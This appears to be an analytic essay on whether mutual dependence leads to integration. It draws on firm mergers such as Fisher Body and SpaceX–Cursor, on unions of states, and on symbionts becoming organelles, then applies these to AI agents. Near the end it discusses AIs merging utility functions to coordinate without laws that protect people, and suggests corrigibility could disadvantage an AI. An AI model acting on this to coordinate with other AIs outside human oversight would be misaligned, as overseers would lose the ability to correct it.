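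Better monitoring moved work towards companies' own fleets, because employers could check that their drivers treated the truck and cargo properly, while better dispatching moved work towards hired carriers, which could fill a truck with other customers' goods on the way back. So even within one industry, easier access to information led to integration or separation depending on what people used it for. AI agents that could inspect each other closely would have both kinds of improvement, and it is hard to guess from trucking which would matter more.

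### The quarrel over Fisher Body

The General Motors and Fisher Body merger has probably persuaded more economists of the hold-up theory than any statistical study. According to Klein and colleagues, GM bought the rest of Fisher because their contract had become too expensive and Fisher would not build its plants where GM wanted them.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, concluded from the historical record that no hold-up had taken place. He argued that Fisher Body had built body plants close to GM's assembly plants. The voting trust that let the Fisher brothers share control of GM's 60 percent stake expired in 1924, two years before the merger. By then the brothers were also working inside GM, and one of them, Lawrence Fisher, took charge of Cadillac in 1925. Because the brothers had large stakes in both companies, they had little to gain by cheating either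 one.

Klein defended his reading the same year in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. He accepted that the contract had worked well at first and argued that the hold-up came later, after demand had outgrown the contract. His main evidence was Fisher's reluctance to pay for a new body plant in Flint, Michigan, next to GM's Buick works. In this account, the hold-up concerned one large investment over a year or two, and was much narrower than in the textbook version.

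If Coase was right, GM must have had another reason to merge. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, argued that GM wanted to coordinate production and inventories more closely, to be sure of enough car bodies, and to have the brothers as executives. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*, argued that the merger made GM more vulnerable to holdup, because the brothers' skills mattered more than the stamping machines and the brothers could threaten to leave after selling their company.

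Coase also pointed to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames for GM with expensive equipment designed for the purpose. It faced much the same danger as Fisher, yet for decades it sold GM a large part of its output while remaining independent. Two cases can't settle how often dependence leads to union, but A. O. Smith's shows that specialised equipment and a dominant customer don't always lead to a merger.

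Both sides agree that GM and Fisher depended on each other and merged, but disagree about whether the dependence caused the merger through hold-up, even with court testimony, company records and decades of research available. This suggests that it is hard to infer why firms merged from the fact that they depended on each other.

### SpaceX, Cursor and OpenAI

In a recent case from the AI industry, a partnership became a merger in about four months. Anysphere, founded in 2022, makes Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. Cursor offered models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anysphere had begun to train its own. When Anysphere announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said it wanted to train much larger models but was short of computing power. SpaceX had plenty because it had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, along with its Colossus data centres,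 in February.

SpaceX also had a weakness in coding. According to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*, xAI had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in this area and had already hired two executives away from Cursor. Cursor was losing customers to Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, one of Cursor's own suppliers.

Each company therefore had what the other needed, but they depended on each other less than this suggests. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026), Cursor gave up an almost complete $2 billion investment that valued it at $50 billion. SpaceX offered $60 billion in shares. If $60 billion was Cursor's payoff with SpaceX and $50 billion was its outside option, its dependence on the deal was about $10 billion, or a sixth of the price. This measure is rough, since an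 investor's valuation of a company is not what a buyer would pay for all of it.

The April agreement, made months before the merger, gave SpaceX a choice between buying Cursor at that price and paying a $10 billion fee to walk away. This protected Cursor from a form of hold-up. Cursor had halted its funding round, so it would have been in a weak position if SpaceX had come back in the summer with a lower offer.

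SpaceX and Cursor also never worked together for long without a merger in view. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* points out that the purchase option and a separate agreement on computing power are both dated 19 April. The terms of the computing agreement are not public, but no such contract had failed before. SpaceX gives a more general explanation in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale. It argues that owning its computing infrastructure and integrating across the whole of AI removes outside bottlenecks, and it lists integrating "all the way to the end customer" among its core principles. A company with that policy might well have bought a coding tool whether or not the two companies already needed each other.

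The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor's shareholders received SpaceX shares, which gave them roughly 3 percent of the combined company, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Because they kept a stake, the deal counts as a merger in the sense used here, though a very unequal one. SpaceX has control and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models.

Two weeks after SpaceX closed its acquisition of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident Musk's companies would keep to its terms. It cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken those terms by using OpenAI's models to train its own. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the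 longest notice the contract allowed, while withholding future models.

Cursor did not depend very deeply on OpenAI, the partner it seemed for a time to have lost by merging with another. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 percent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have kept using OpenAI's models through their own accounts or a cloud company. Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

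OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, whose misuse OpenAI had worried about in August. The agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and OpenAI said technical progress by both teams made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

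The case gives only modest support to the claim that dependence causes integration. Cursor needed computing power and SpaceX needed coding expertise, and they merged, but neither had much sunk investment in the other when they agreed to the option. The merger endangered Cursor's use of OpenAI's models, because Cursor's new owner was OpenAI's rival, but did not end it. Within about three months the parties had repaired the relationship with a better contract. If anything, the dispute with OpenAI is evidence that contracting can work, since two companies whose leaders had just fought each other in court still found terms they could accept.

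It also shows that a company may lose its other partners when it merges with their competitor, a risk that the simple models of two partners leave out. According to AI Central, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, which makes another coding tool. A company that relies on several rival suppliers can have good reason to stay independent of all of them.

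SpaceX has an even larger relationship with Anthropic, but the two have not merged. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029 ($15 billion a year at the full rate), according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so each company seems to think it could handle losing the other within three months.

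### States that unite and states that stay apart

States have no court above them that can reliably enforce a contract, so dependent states might seem to need union more than dependent firms do. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, Karl Deutsch and colleagues (1957) asked how groups of people stopped expecting war with one another. They called such a group a security community and distinguished two kinds. In an amalgamated security community, formerly independent units have a common government, as the American states do. In a pluralistic one, members like the United States and Canada keep separate governments but are confident they will settle disputes without fighting.

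The researchers compared historical cases from Western Europe and North America, including the union of England and Scotland, the unifications of Germany and Italy, and the break-up of the Habsburg Empire. They concluded that pluralistic communities were easier to create and preserve than amalgamated ones. An amalgamated community needed a long list of conditions, including compatible values, expected economic gains, growing administrative ability and many channels of communication between the populations. They thought perhaps three conditions were essential for a pluralistic one. The members' main values had to be compatible, the governments had to be able to respond to each other's needs without violence, and each had to be able to predict what the others would do.

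Norway and Sweden shared a king from 1814, and the arrangement caused repeated quarrels until Norway left peacefully in 1905. The two countries have not come close to war since, so separation gave them a steadier peace than partial union had.

Deutsch and his colleagues found only one pluralistic community that had ended in war, that of Austria and Prussia in the German Confederation, which broke down in 1866, and they doubted that it had ever been a security community. The comparison has a weakness, because failures of this kind are much easier to leave out than the collapse of a common government. When two separate states go to war, a historian can always conclude that they had never really been confident of peace. The researchers also had only a modest number of cases, from one part of the world, so their ranking is only suggestive.

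In Germany, too, trade came before union. From 1834 most German states joined a customs union led by Prussia, and by 1871 they were part of one empire. But in 1866 several members of the customs union, including Bavaria and Hanover, fought against Prussia on Austria's side. Prussia then annexed Hanover. Bavaria later entered the empire by treaty and kept its own railways, postal service and, in peacetime, its army. The customs union may have made unification easier, but which states Prussia absorbed and which could still negotiate depended on the war.

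Economists have since argued that trade can have the opposite effect. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) starts from a trade-off in the size of countries. A large country gives its people a large home market but must govern groups who want different things. A small country is poor if borders block trade, because its market is small, but with free trade it can sell to the world and still choose its own policies.

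Suppose a region would lose 30 units of welfare if it could no longer trade with the rest of its country, and loses 12 by living under policies made for the majority. If independence would end all that trade, the region should stay. If 70 percent of the trade would survive a new border, the region would lose only 9 by leaving, and would be better off alone. It breaks even when 60 percent survives, because it then loses 40 percent of 30, or 12. The region depends on its neighbours' markets equally in each case, but it benefits from a common government only when a border would block more than 40 percent of the trade.

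The three economists tested this in two ways. They found that large countries tended to grow faster than small ones, but that this advantage shrank as countries became more open to trade. They also linked the freer trade of the late twentieth century to the rise in the number of countries, from 74 in 1946 to 192 in 1995. The growth result is the stronger evidence, because much of the rise in the number of countries came from the end of the European empires and then of the Soviet Union, which had many causes. Small countries also have to trade a lot anyway, so a country's size affects its openness as well as the reverse.

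Open trade lets states depend on each other without a common government, much as cheap, reliable contracts let firms depend on each other without a common owner. If AI made exchange between separate agents as easy as exchange inside one, the agents could become less inclined to unite even as they became more dependent on each other. This argument bears directly on the premise that the cost of contracting between AI agents will not fall by as much as the cost of merging.

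### The partnerships nobody counts

Examples of dependence leading to union are easy to find because mergers leave records. Companies announce them, regulators review them, and historians write about the founding of states. Two firms that renew a supply contract for the tenth time leave very little evidence, and a partnership that quietly fails may leave none.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pairs of firms that depend deeply on each other, 50 pairs merge over twenty years, 250 break up and 700 carry on as before. Only 5 percent of the dependent pairs merge, but a researcher who starts with the 50 mergers will find deep dependence in every case and may think it a powerful cause. If 1 percent of other pairs merged, dependence would make a merger five times as likely, but 95 percent of dependent pairs would still remain separate.

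Studies that compare integrated and separate partners in one industry avoid part of this problem but have other gaps. Joskow's contracts were all in force in a single year, and such a sample contains too many long contracts. If firms sign one 20-year contract and one 1-year contract every year, 20 long contracts and one short one will be in force on any given day. The sample therefore exaggerates how long contracts usually last, but this bias does not explain why plants at the mine had longer contracts than other plants.

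Another gap in the data makes contracts look safer than they are. Firms that expect to be held up may buy general-purpose equipment or never start the project, as in the example of the tool that nobody builds. Researchers then mostly observe separate partners who had reason to trust their contracts. The data omit these failures of contracting as well as its quiet successes, and nobody knows which group is larger.

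## How a symbiont becomes part of its host

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, and chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that lived independently. They are now organelles, or working parts of a cell, and cannot live outside one. No firms or states have united so completely. Biologists can also study living partnerships at many earlier stages, which helps them learn what turns dependence into union.

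### From free-living bacterium to organelle

The bacterium first has to get inside another cell and survive there, becoming an endosymbiont (a bacterium that lives inside its host's body or cells). The cell may swallow the bacterium as food and fail to digest it, or the bacterium may invade as a parasite. Biologists disagree about which happened with mitochondria, and the review *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* discusses versions of both.

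Some hosts pick up their symbionts from soil or seawater in every generation, which biologists call horizontal transmission. In vertical transmission, parents pass the symbionts to their offspring. A symbiont passed on only this way leaves descendants only if its host does.

Suppose a mutation lets a strain of bacteria multiply faster but reduces the host's offspring by a fifth. The strain may still spread if it can infect new hosts, but if it passes only from parent to offspring and is the only strain in the host, it loses a fifth of its future hosts. The strain's success depends less on the host's when several strains live in one host, because a fast-growing strain can still crowd out the others.

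A bacterium living inside a cell gets many substances from its host. It no longer needs its own genes for making those substances, so mutations can disable the genes without affecting its survival, and eventually the genes disappear. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller et al., 2024) reports that in extreme cases 200 or fewer protein-coding genes remain. A bacterium that has lost this many genes can no longer live independently.

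The host can make up for some of the losses with genes in its own nucleus. Some of these genes were always the host's, some moved there from the symbiont, and others came from unrelated bacteria. But a protein made outside the symbiont has to cross the symbiont's membranes. The machinery bacteria use to export proteins cannot simply run in reverse. Sørensen and colleagues think the complexity of import machinery is probably a main obstacle to becoming an organelle. Once proteins can get in, the symbiont can lose even essential genes, as long as the host supplies what they used to make.

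Mitochondria and chloroplasts have gone furthest along this route. Their ancestors entered other cells more than 1.5 billion years ago. Today a mitochondrion's genome encodes at most 66 proteins and a chloroplast's at most 240. The host makes hundreds of other proteins for each organelle, most of them with a short tag that directs them to channels in the organelle's membranes. These channels have changed so much that biologists can't easily tell how import began, so they look for clues in younger partnerships.

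*Paulinella* is a freshwater amoeba that acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Each amoeba has two of the bacterium's descendants, called chromatophores, and passes one to the new cell when it divides. The chromatophore has lost about two thirds of its genes. It imports hundreds of proteins, most of them encoded by the amoeba's own genes and a minority by genes that moved out of the chromatophore.

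Which genes a symbiont loses may matter more than how many. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* argues that the amoeba *Paulinella* gained control of its chromatophore quickly because the chromatophore lost a few genes with central roles, including some needed to copy its DNA. Even if the chromatophore still makes nearly everything it needs to replicate, it cannot replicate without the missing protein, and the amoeba's genes determine the supply. The ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze had similar control over its franchisees, who owned all their equipment except one rented part.

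The third case is *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, a marine alga. It contains a bacterium, UCYN-A, that fixes nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into compounds living things can use. The two have evolved together for about 91 million years. UCYN-A has lost the genes for photosynthesis and gets its carbon from the alga, which receives nitrogen in return. Each alga has a single UCYN-A, which divides in step with the alga and imports more than 350 of its proteins. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) concludes that UCYN-A has become an early-stage organelle and names it the nitroplast.

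Biologists have found no genes that moved from UCYN-A to the alga's nucleus. Gene transfer, which played a large part in the history of mitochondria, therefore does not seem necessary for a symbiont to become part of its host. The three lineages import proteins by different mechanisms, so protein import has evolved more than once.

### Where the symbiont ends and the organelle begins

Biologists disagree about when to call a symbiont an organelle. The usual test is whether the symbiont relies on proteins imported from the host for some functions other than nutrition. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) traces this test to Cavalier-Smith and Lee in 1985.

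Other tests for an organelle, such as gene loss, are too broad. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle* points out that the chromatophore has lost roughly as many genes as *Buchnera*, a bacterium that makes nutrients for aphids, yet biologists do not regard *Buchnera* as an organelle. According to *What's in a name?*, the biologist Peter Sitte thought that living inside a cell, evolving together, exchanging genes and being unable to live apart were each insufficient on their own.

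The import test looked clear while mitochondria and chloroplasts were the only known cases. Since then researchers have found host proteins in or on several symbionts, in very different numbers. Sørensen and colleagues review the evidence:

| Symbiont | Host | Time together (years) | Host proteins found in or on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Nearly all complex cells | Over 1.5 billion | Hundreds |
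| Chromatophore | *Paulinella*, an amoeba | 90–140 million | Hundreds |
| UCYN-A | *Braarudosphaera*, an alga | About 91 million | More than 350 |
| *Kinetoplastibacterium* | *Angomonas*, a single-celled insect gut-dweller | 40–120 million | 7 |
| Spheroid body | *Epithemia*, an alga | 12–35 million | 6 |
| *Buchnera* | Pea aphid | Over 100 million | 1 |

The low counts are probably underestimates. The search for host proteins in *Buchnera* detected only 1,940 of the aphid's more than 34,000 predicted proteins. But some of the proteins counted for *Angomonas* and *Epithemia* may sit on the symbiont's surface rather than inside it. Even so, *Buchnera* seems much less integrated than UCYN-A despite having spent about as long with its host, so time and mutual need evidently don't turn every symbiont into an organelle.

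This dispute is partly about a word, but it also shows that integration and dependence do not always occur together. Pea aphids and *Buchnera* need each other, although *Buchnera* fails the usual test for an organelle. UCYN-A passes that test, and a 2026 review, *Living together*, counts it as the fourth known case of a bacterium becoming an organelle. Yet Sørensen and colleagues note that its host, *Braarudosphaera*, can lose it in the laboratory if researchers supply nitrogen compounds.

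The alga's dependence on UCYN-A varies with its outside option, as a firm's does. It would lose a great deal without UCYN-A in open ocean with little usable nitrogen, but much less in a flask of fertiliser. UCYN-A has no such alternative to the alga, since nobody has managed to grow it alone.

### What goes with dependence

The best comparative evidence comes from *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017). The paper compiled published experiments in which researchers removed bacteria from a host and measured the effect on its fitness, for example through its survival, size or number of offspring. A larger drop in fitness meant greater dependence. The data covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, mostly insects but also plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. The paper included only bacteria reported to benefit the host in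 some way.

Removing vertically transmitted symbionts cut host fitness by 52 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for symbionts that hosts acquired from the environment. Fitness also fell more when hosts lost bacteria that fed them (43 percent) than when they lost bacteria that protected them from enemies (28 percent). This may be because a host needs nutrients in every generation but needs protection only when enemies are present.

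The comparison most relevant to trade is among symbionts that supply nutrients. Removing those transmitted vertically cut host fitness by 61 percent, compared with 19 percent for the others. Hosts in both groups received nutrients from their partners, but dependence was about three times as great where the symbiont's reproduction was also tied to the host's.

Fisher and colleagues also had age estimates for 54 of the partnerships, and the older ones were not significantly more dependent. This is weak evidence against the idea that partners simply grow more dependent the longer they stay together, because the ages are hard to estimate and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

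The main results are uncertain too. After Fisher and colleagues accounted for how the species are related, the 95 percent interval for the effect of transmission ran from a very large difference to a small one in the opposite direction, though their significance tests still supported a real difference. The experiments used different methods, and some of the most dependent hosts are missing because researchers cannot remove their bacteria. Leaving out these hosts probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

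The study is also correlational. Vertical transmission may lead to dependence by giving the same two lineages time to adapt to each other. But dependence could also lead to vertical transmission, because a host that already needs a bacterium has more to gain from passing it to its offspring.

Some species don't fit the pattern. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* cannot live without the bacteria that feed it, but each generation acquires them from its surroundings. Aphids reliably pass the protective bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young, but lose no appreciable fitness without it. *Riftia*'s bacteria can live without the worm, and the worm's complete dependence on them has not made the two into one organism.

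### Why a symbiont would give up living alone

A symbiont that can live alone and also benefit from a host has two ways to reproduce, so it is puzzling that any lineage gives one of them up. Nguyen and van Baalen (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, built a model of the symbiont's side of this choice. A new variant spreads when

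*ρ* + *h* × *n* > *h* + *μ*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which a free-living symbiont reproduces, *h* is the rate at which it finds hosts, *n* is the average number of free-living offspring from each stay in a host, and *μ* is the symbiont's death rate outside a host. The right-hand side is the rate at which symbionts leave the free-living state, either by entering a host or by dying.

Suppose *h* is 2 and *μ* is 1, so the right-hand side is 3. If each stay in a host yields 1.2 offspring, hosts contribute 2.4, and the symbiont needs an independent reproduction rate above 0.6 to spread. If each stay yields 2 offspring, hosts contribute 4, and the symbiont can spread without reproducing independently. Its numbers then grow until crowding and a shortage of free hosts make the two sides equal. An otherwise identical variant that also reproduces a little outside the host will then take over.

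Complete dependence therefore evolves in this model only if independence has a drawback. Nguyen and van Baalen assume that effort spent finding hosts leaves less for reproduction. Even then, symbionts give up independent reproduction completely only when they reproduce very well inside hosts. Under many combinations of conditions they keep some of it, and Nguyen and van Baalen conclude that this should be the usual outcome.

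Some bacteria fit the idea that reaching a host takes resources. The anthrax bacterium forms tough spores that help it reach new hosts, and it cannot reproduce outside a host. The cholera bacterium forms no spores and can still reproduce outside a host. *Campylobacter jejuni* does not fit well, since it also forms no spores but seems unable to reproduce outside a host. Nguyen and van Baalen add that many symbionts that appear unable to live alone in nature can do so in a laboratory.

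Nguyen and van Baalen's model keeps the number of hosts fixed and does not let hosts evolve. Its worked cases also leave out vertical transmission, the condition Fisher and colleagues link to dependence. The model therefore applies best to partners that have to keep finding each other. Nguyen and van Baalen accept that a bacterium might become dependent without an intermediate stage if a host swallowed it and then passed it only to its own offspring.

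Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, let both partners evolve. They separate how far each partner has lost the ability to grow alone from how far the two reproduce as a unit. They find that mutual dependence rises faster than joint reproduction in the early stages. If that is right, many partners should need each other without having become one organism.

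Whether dependence rises at all in the model depends on how many joined pairs the environment can support. It is enough if

*K*<sub>pairs</sub> > *a* × *K*<sub>hosts</sub> × *K*<sub>symbionts</sub> / *d*

where each *K* is the largest population that the environment can hold, *a* is the rate at which free partners join and *d* the rate at which pairs separate. In one set of simulations the environment could hold 100 hosts and 200 symbionts, with *a* at 0.1 and *d* at 50, so the threshold was 40 pairs. Dependence did not evolve when there was room for only 10 pairs, but it did with room for 50 or 500. How fast the pairs multiplied made no difference to this. Partners in the model need somewhere that they can live well together, and a faster start there does not make up for a lack of room.

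The resulting dependence is often unequal. Athreya and colleagues assume that symbionts outnumber hosts and multiply faster. Symbionts therefore evolve faster and become completely dependent first. In the basic model, natural selection then stops favouring greater dependence in the host. In a version where joined partners can also produce free-living offspring, the host evolves back to complete independence while the symbiont remains dependent.

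These models are simple, but their predictions about rarity fit the record. Many species carry endosymbionts, but biologists recognise only about four origins of organelles from free-living bacteria. The count may miss partnerships that went extinct.

### Whether the host is in control

In *Endosymbiosis*, Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) question the common assumption that endosymbiosis benefits both partners, even for organelles and for symbionts that provide food. The alternative is that the host exploits and controls the symbiont. This is difficult to test on mitochondria because nobody can compare them with free-living mitochondria.

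*Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled pond organism with green algae inside it. The algae give it sugar and oxygen, and it gives them nitrogen. The partners can still live apart, so Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew each with and without the other at several light levels.

In bright light with little food, *Paramecium* grew about five times as fast with algae as without them. In the dark, those with algae died faster than they reproduced. Algae living alone did better as the light increased, but those inside *Paramecium* were scarcest in the brightest light. Lowe and colleagues therefore concluded that the host was holding their numbers down. The host needs fewer algae in bright light because each one produces more sugar.

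Algae inside the host also used light less efficiently, which suggests that the host kept them short of nitrogen. Some algae escaped and lived freely beside their former hosts, but only in dim light, where the host gained nothing from having them. No tested condition benefited both partners. In the wild, *Paramecium* might protect its algae from viruses or predators, a benefit the experiment left out.

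Corals may treat their algae similarly. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reports that these algae double in about 3 days when living freely and in 70 to 100 days inside a coral. The algae give the coral about 95 percent of what they make by photosynthesis.

A union like this can last if hosts make life outside them worse for the symbiont, as in a model by Law and Dieckmann that Sørensen and colleagues explain in their 2019 review. Suppose an alga would leave 10 offspring in a pond with no hosts, but only 6 in a pond full of hosts, because it must put so much energy into avoiding capture. Inside a host it leaves 7. Natural selection then favours algae that stay, and both partners can gain from vertical transmission, although the algae would be best off if the hosts did not exist.

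By the earlier measure, the alga's dependence on its host is at first 7 − 6 = 1. If the alga then loses the genes it needs to live alone, its outside option falls to 0 and its dependence rises to 7. A partner can thus become more dependent because its outside option falls, even if it gets no more from the relationship than before. An observer who saw only the final stage might suppose that mutual benefit had brought the two interdependent organisms together.

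Symbionts can also exploit their hosts. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts, which inferred that 32 began as parasites and 9 as mutually beneficial partners, with one unclear. *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Hoffmann and Cooper, 2024) likewise notes that new endosymbionts of insects and their relatives tend to be parasitic. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) finds in theoretical work that conditions usually favour exploitation by the symbiont, especially when each host cell contains many symbionts. Its model often ends in a stalemate.

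A parasite can become necessary to its host without providing anything new. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, describes symbionts that take over or work their way into a basic process in the host. The host would then die without the symbiont, but it may be no better off than its ancestors were. In one experiment, the biologist Kwang Jeon kept amoebae that bacteria had infected by chance, and after some years the amoebae could no longer live without the bacteria.

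The evidence that hosts control their symbionts is strong for *Paramecium* and reasonable for corals, but it does not establish that hosts are usually in control. It does show that a union can be stable even if it did not benefit both partners at the start and they do not share control equally later. In the terms used for firms and agents, many of these unions look more like absorption than merger.

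Organelles are harder to classify. The host's nucleus controls most of what a mitochondrion does, and the mitochondrion cannot leave, so in those respects the host has absorbed it. But mitochondria still copy their own DNA and have left enormous numbers of descendants, and their genes can conflict with those in the nucleus.

### Replacing a degraded symbiont

Gene loss can eventually make a symbiont work less and less well while its host still depends on it. Biologists have called this trap the evolutionary rabbit hole.

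Weevils are a large family of beetles, and many of them have carried a bacterium called *Nardonella* for over 100 million years. The bacterium has only about 200 genes left, and it now only helps the beetle make tyrosine, which the beetle needs for its hard shell. *Nardonella* has lost the gene for the last step, but in the red palm weevil, the beetle's own enzymes appear to enter the bacterium and carry out that step.

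A different bacterium replaced *Nardonella* in the ancestors of grain weevils about 20 million years ago. Its genome is roughly twenty times as large as *Nardonella*'s, though it has also begun to decay. Grain weevils control the new bacterium's growth with a small protein, ColA, that weevils probably used on symbionts long before this one arrived. The hosts' means of control thus seems to have outlasted the symbiont it evolved for. Nobody has shown that *Nardonella*'s poor condition caused the replacement, and one well-described example is little evidence of how often such replacements happen.

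The case shows that two partners can need each other in different ways. The weevil needs certain nutrients, which another bacterium may be able to provide, while *Nardonella* can live only in weevils. A test that separated them would find that each depends deeply on the other, but it would not show that another bacterium might replace *Nardonella*.

### What carries over to AI agents

Trade alone seems to do little to merge two organisms into one. Many hosts and bacteria have exchanged nutrients for millions of years and can still live apart. Partners are more likely to merge when they share a fate and at least one can no longer function alone.

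Suppose the forecasting agent sells forecasts to the warehouse agent but runs on its own servers and has other customers. If the warehouse agent closes down, the forecaster loses some income. Now suppose the forecaster runs only on the warehouse agent's servers, gets a new copy only when a new warehouse opens, and has deleted the software it used for other customers. It may sell the same forecasts as before, but it is now much closer to being an organelle. A shared fate and lost abilities may therefore help predict whether two agents will combine.

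The loss of ability may be less permanent in AI agents. A bacterium whose lineage has lost a gene can regain it only by acquiring a copy from elsewhere, but an agent can restore a deleted ability in minutes if its operator has kept the old weights and software. Agents would lose independence as permanently as bacteria do only if nobody kept a usable backup, or if the backup went out of date as the world changed.

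A more basic difference is that the bacteria that became mitochondria never agreed to do so. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants under present conditions, even if it leads to inescapable dependence a million generations later. An agent that can plan ahead could foresee that dependence and keep a second supplier, or ask for compensation before giving up an ability. The gradual loss of independence common among symbionts may therefore be a poor guide to how such agents would behave.

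Symbionts also have no contracts, and nothing like bargaining over the terms of a merger. Some hosts do punish poor partners, as legumes do with root bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen, and this works somewhat like the threat of lost business between firms. But two organisms cannot agree today on what each will owe the other in ten years, as a coal mine and a power plant can. Biology therefore cannot show whether partners with good contracts would still merge, and the argument about AI agents depends heavily on that.

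Foresight could also make union easier. A symbiont evolves into an organelle through many small steps, each of which must be viable on its own, while agents could plan a merger and complete it at once. Agents could also threaten each other, which bacteria cannot do. So it is hard to say whether agents would unite more or less often than symbionts do.

The biological case would fit AI better if nobody planned the outcome. Operators might try many combinations of agents, copy the combinations that performed best and delete the rest, without asking why they worked. Agents selected this way could lose the ability to work separately even though neither they nor their operators had decided that they should.

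## How AI agents could merge

The third premise is that AI agents can merge far more easily than firms, organisms or states. Whether that is true depends on what merging means for software, because people use the word for several different operations. Two agents can build a joint successor, a new agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals and takes over everything they own. A developer can average the numbers inside two models, which is called weight merging, or train one model to imitate several others. One agent can also replace its partner with copies of itself.

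| Operation | What comes together | Merger or absorption? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a joint successor | Both agents' goals, and control of their resources | Merger, as long as both goals count |
| Weight merging | Mostly skills | Neither in itself, since whoever owns the new model sets its task |
| Training one model on the outputs of several | The skills and habits that the trainer selects | Neither in itself, for the same reason |
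| Replacing a partner with copies | Nothing, since one agent takes over the other's work | Absorption, if the copies also take over the partner's resources |

Developers already do the second and third routinely. The joint successor, which fits the argument best, is so far only a proposal.

### Adding two goals together

The best-known argument that AIs could merge easily is Wei Dai's suggestion that they could combine their utility functions. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he draws two consequences. First, AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful AIs would rely on such laws, and that the same laws could protect people. Second, a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change it, apparently could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible in the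 same way, so this safety measure might leave it at a disadvantage against AIs that are free to merge.

Combining utility functions usually means adding them up with weights. If *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> score outcomes for the two agents, the successor tries to make this sum as large as possible:

*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>

The weights add up to 1, and the agents settle them by bargaining.

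This form rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem for an agent that acts for two principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would do better for one principal without doing worse for the other. When the principals hold the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

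The reason is geometric. If we plot each policy as a point, the first principal's expected utility is on the horizontal axis and the second's is on the vertical axis. The agent can choose randomly between any two policies, so every point on the line between them is also available, which makes the set of points convex. At any point on the set's outer edge, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

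Say a successor has 100 units of computing power to divide between two goals, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each utility is the square root of the units its goal receives, extra units matter less and less, and the successor chooses the first goal's share *x* to maximise

0.6√*x* + 0.4√(100 − *x*)

It keeps moving units to whichever goal gains more from the next one and stops when 0.6/√*x* = 0.4/√(100 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives *x*/(100 − *x*) = 2.25, so the first goal gets about 69 units and the second about 31.

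With linear utilities, each unit is worth as much as the one before, and the sum becomes 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*). Each unit moved from the second goal to the first adds 0.2, so the successor puts all 100 into the first. The second agent gets nothing, despite having negotiated a weight of 0.4. If the weights were 0.49 and 0.51, the first agent would get nothing. With equal weights, the sum is the same however the successor divides the units.

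When utilities are linear, no choice of weights makes the successor prefer a 60–40 split. The agents could add a lottery that gives the first goal a 60 percent chance of getting all 100 units. An agent with a linear utility values that chance as much as a certain 60 units. An agent with a square-root utility would prefer the certain 60 units, because it values them at √60, or about 7.7, and the lottery at 0.6 × √100 = 6.

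The alternative is to design the successor to give each goal a fixed share of its resources. This is simpler, but it looks less like a merger, because two separate agents with a good contract could also keep separate budgets for two goals.

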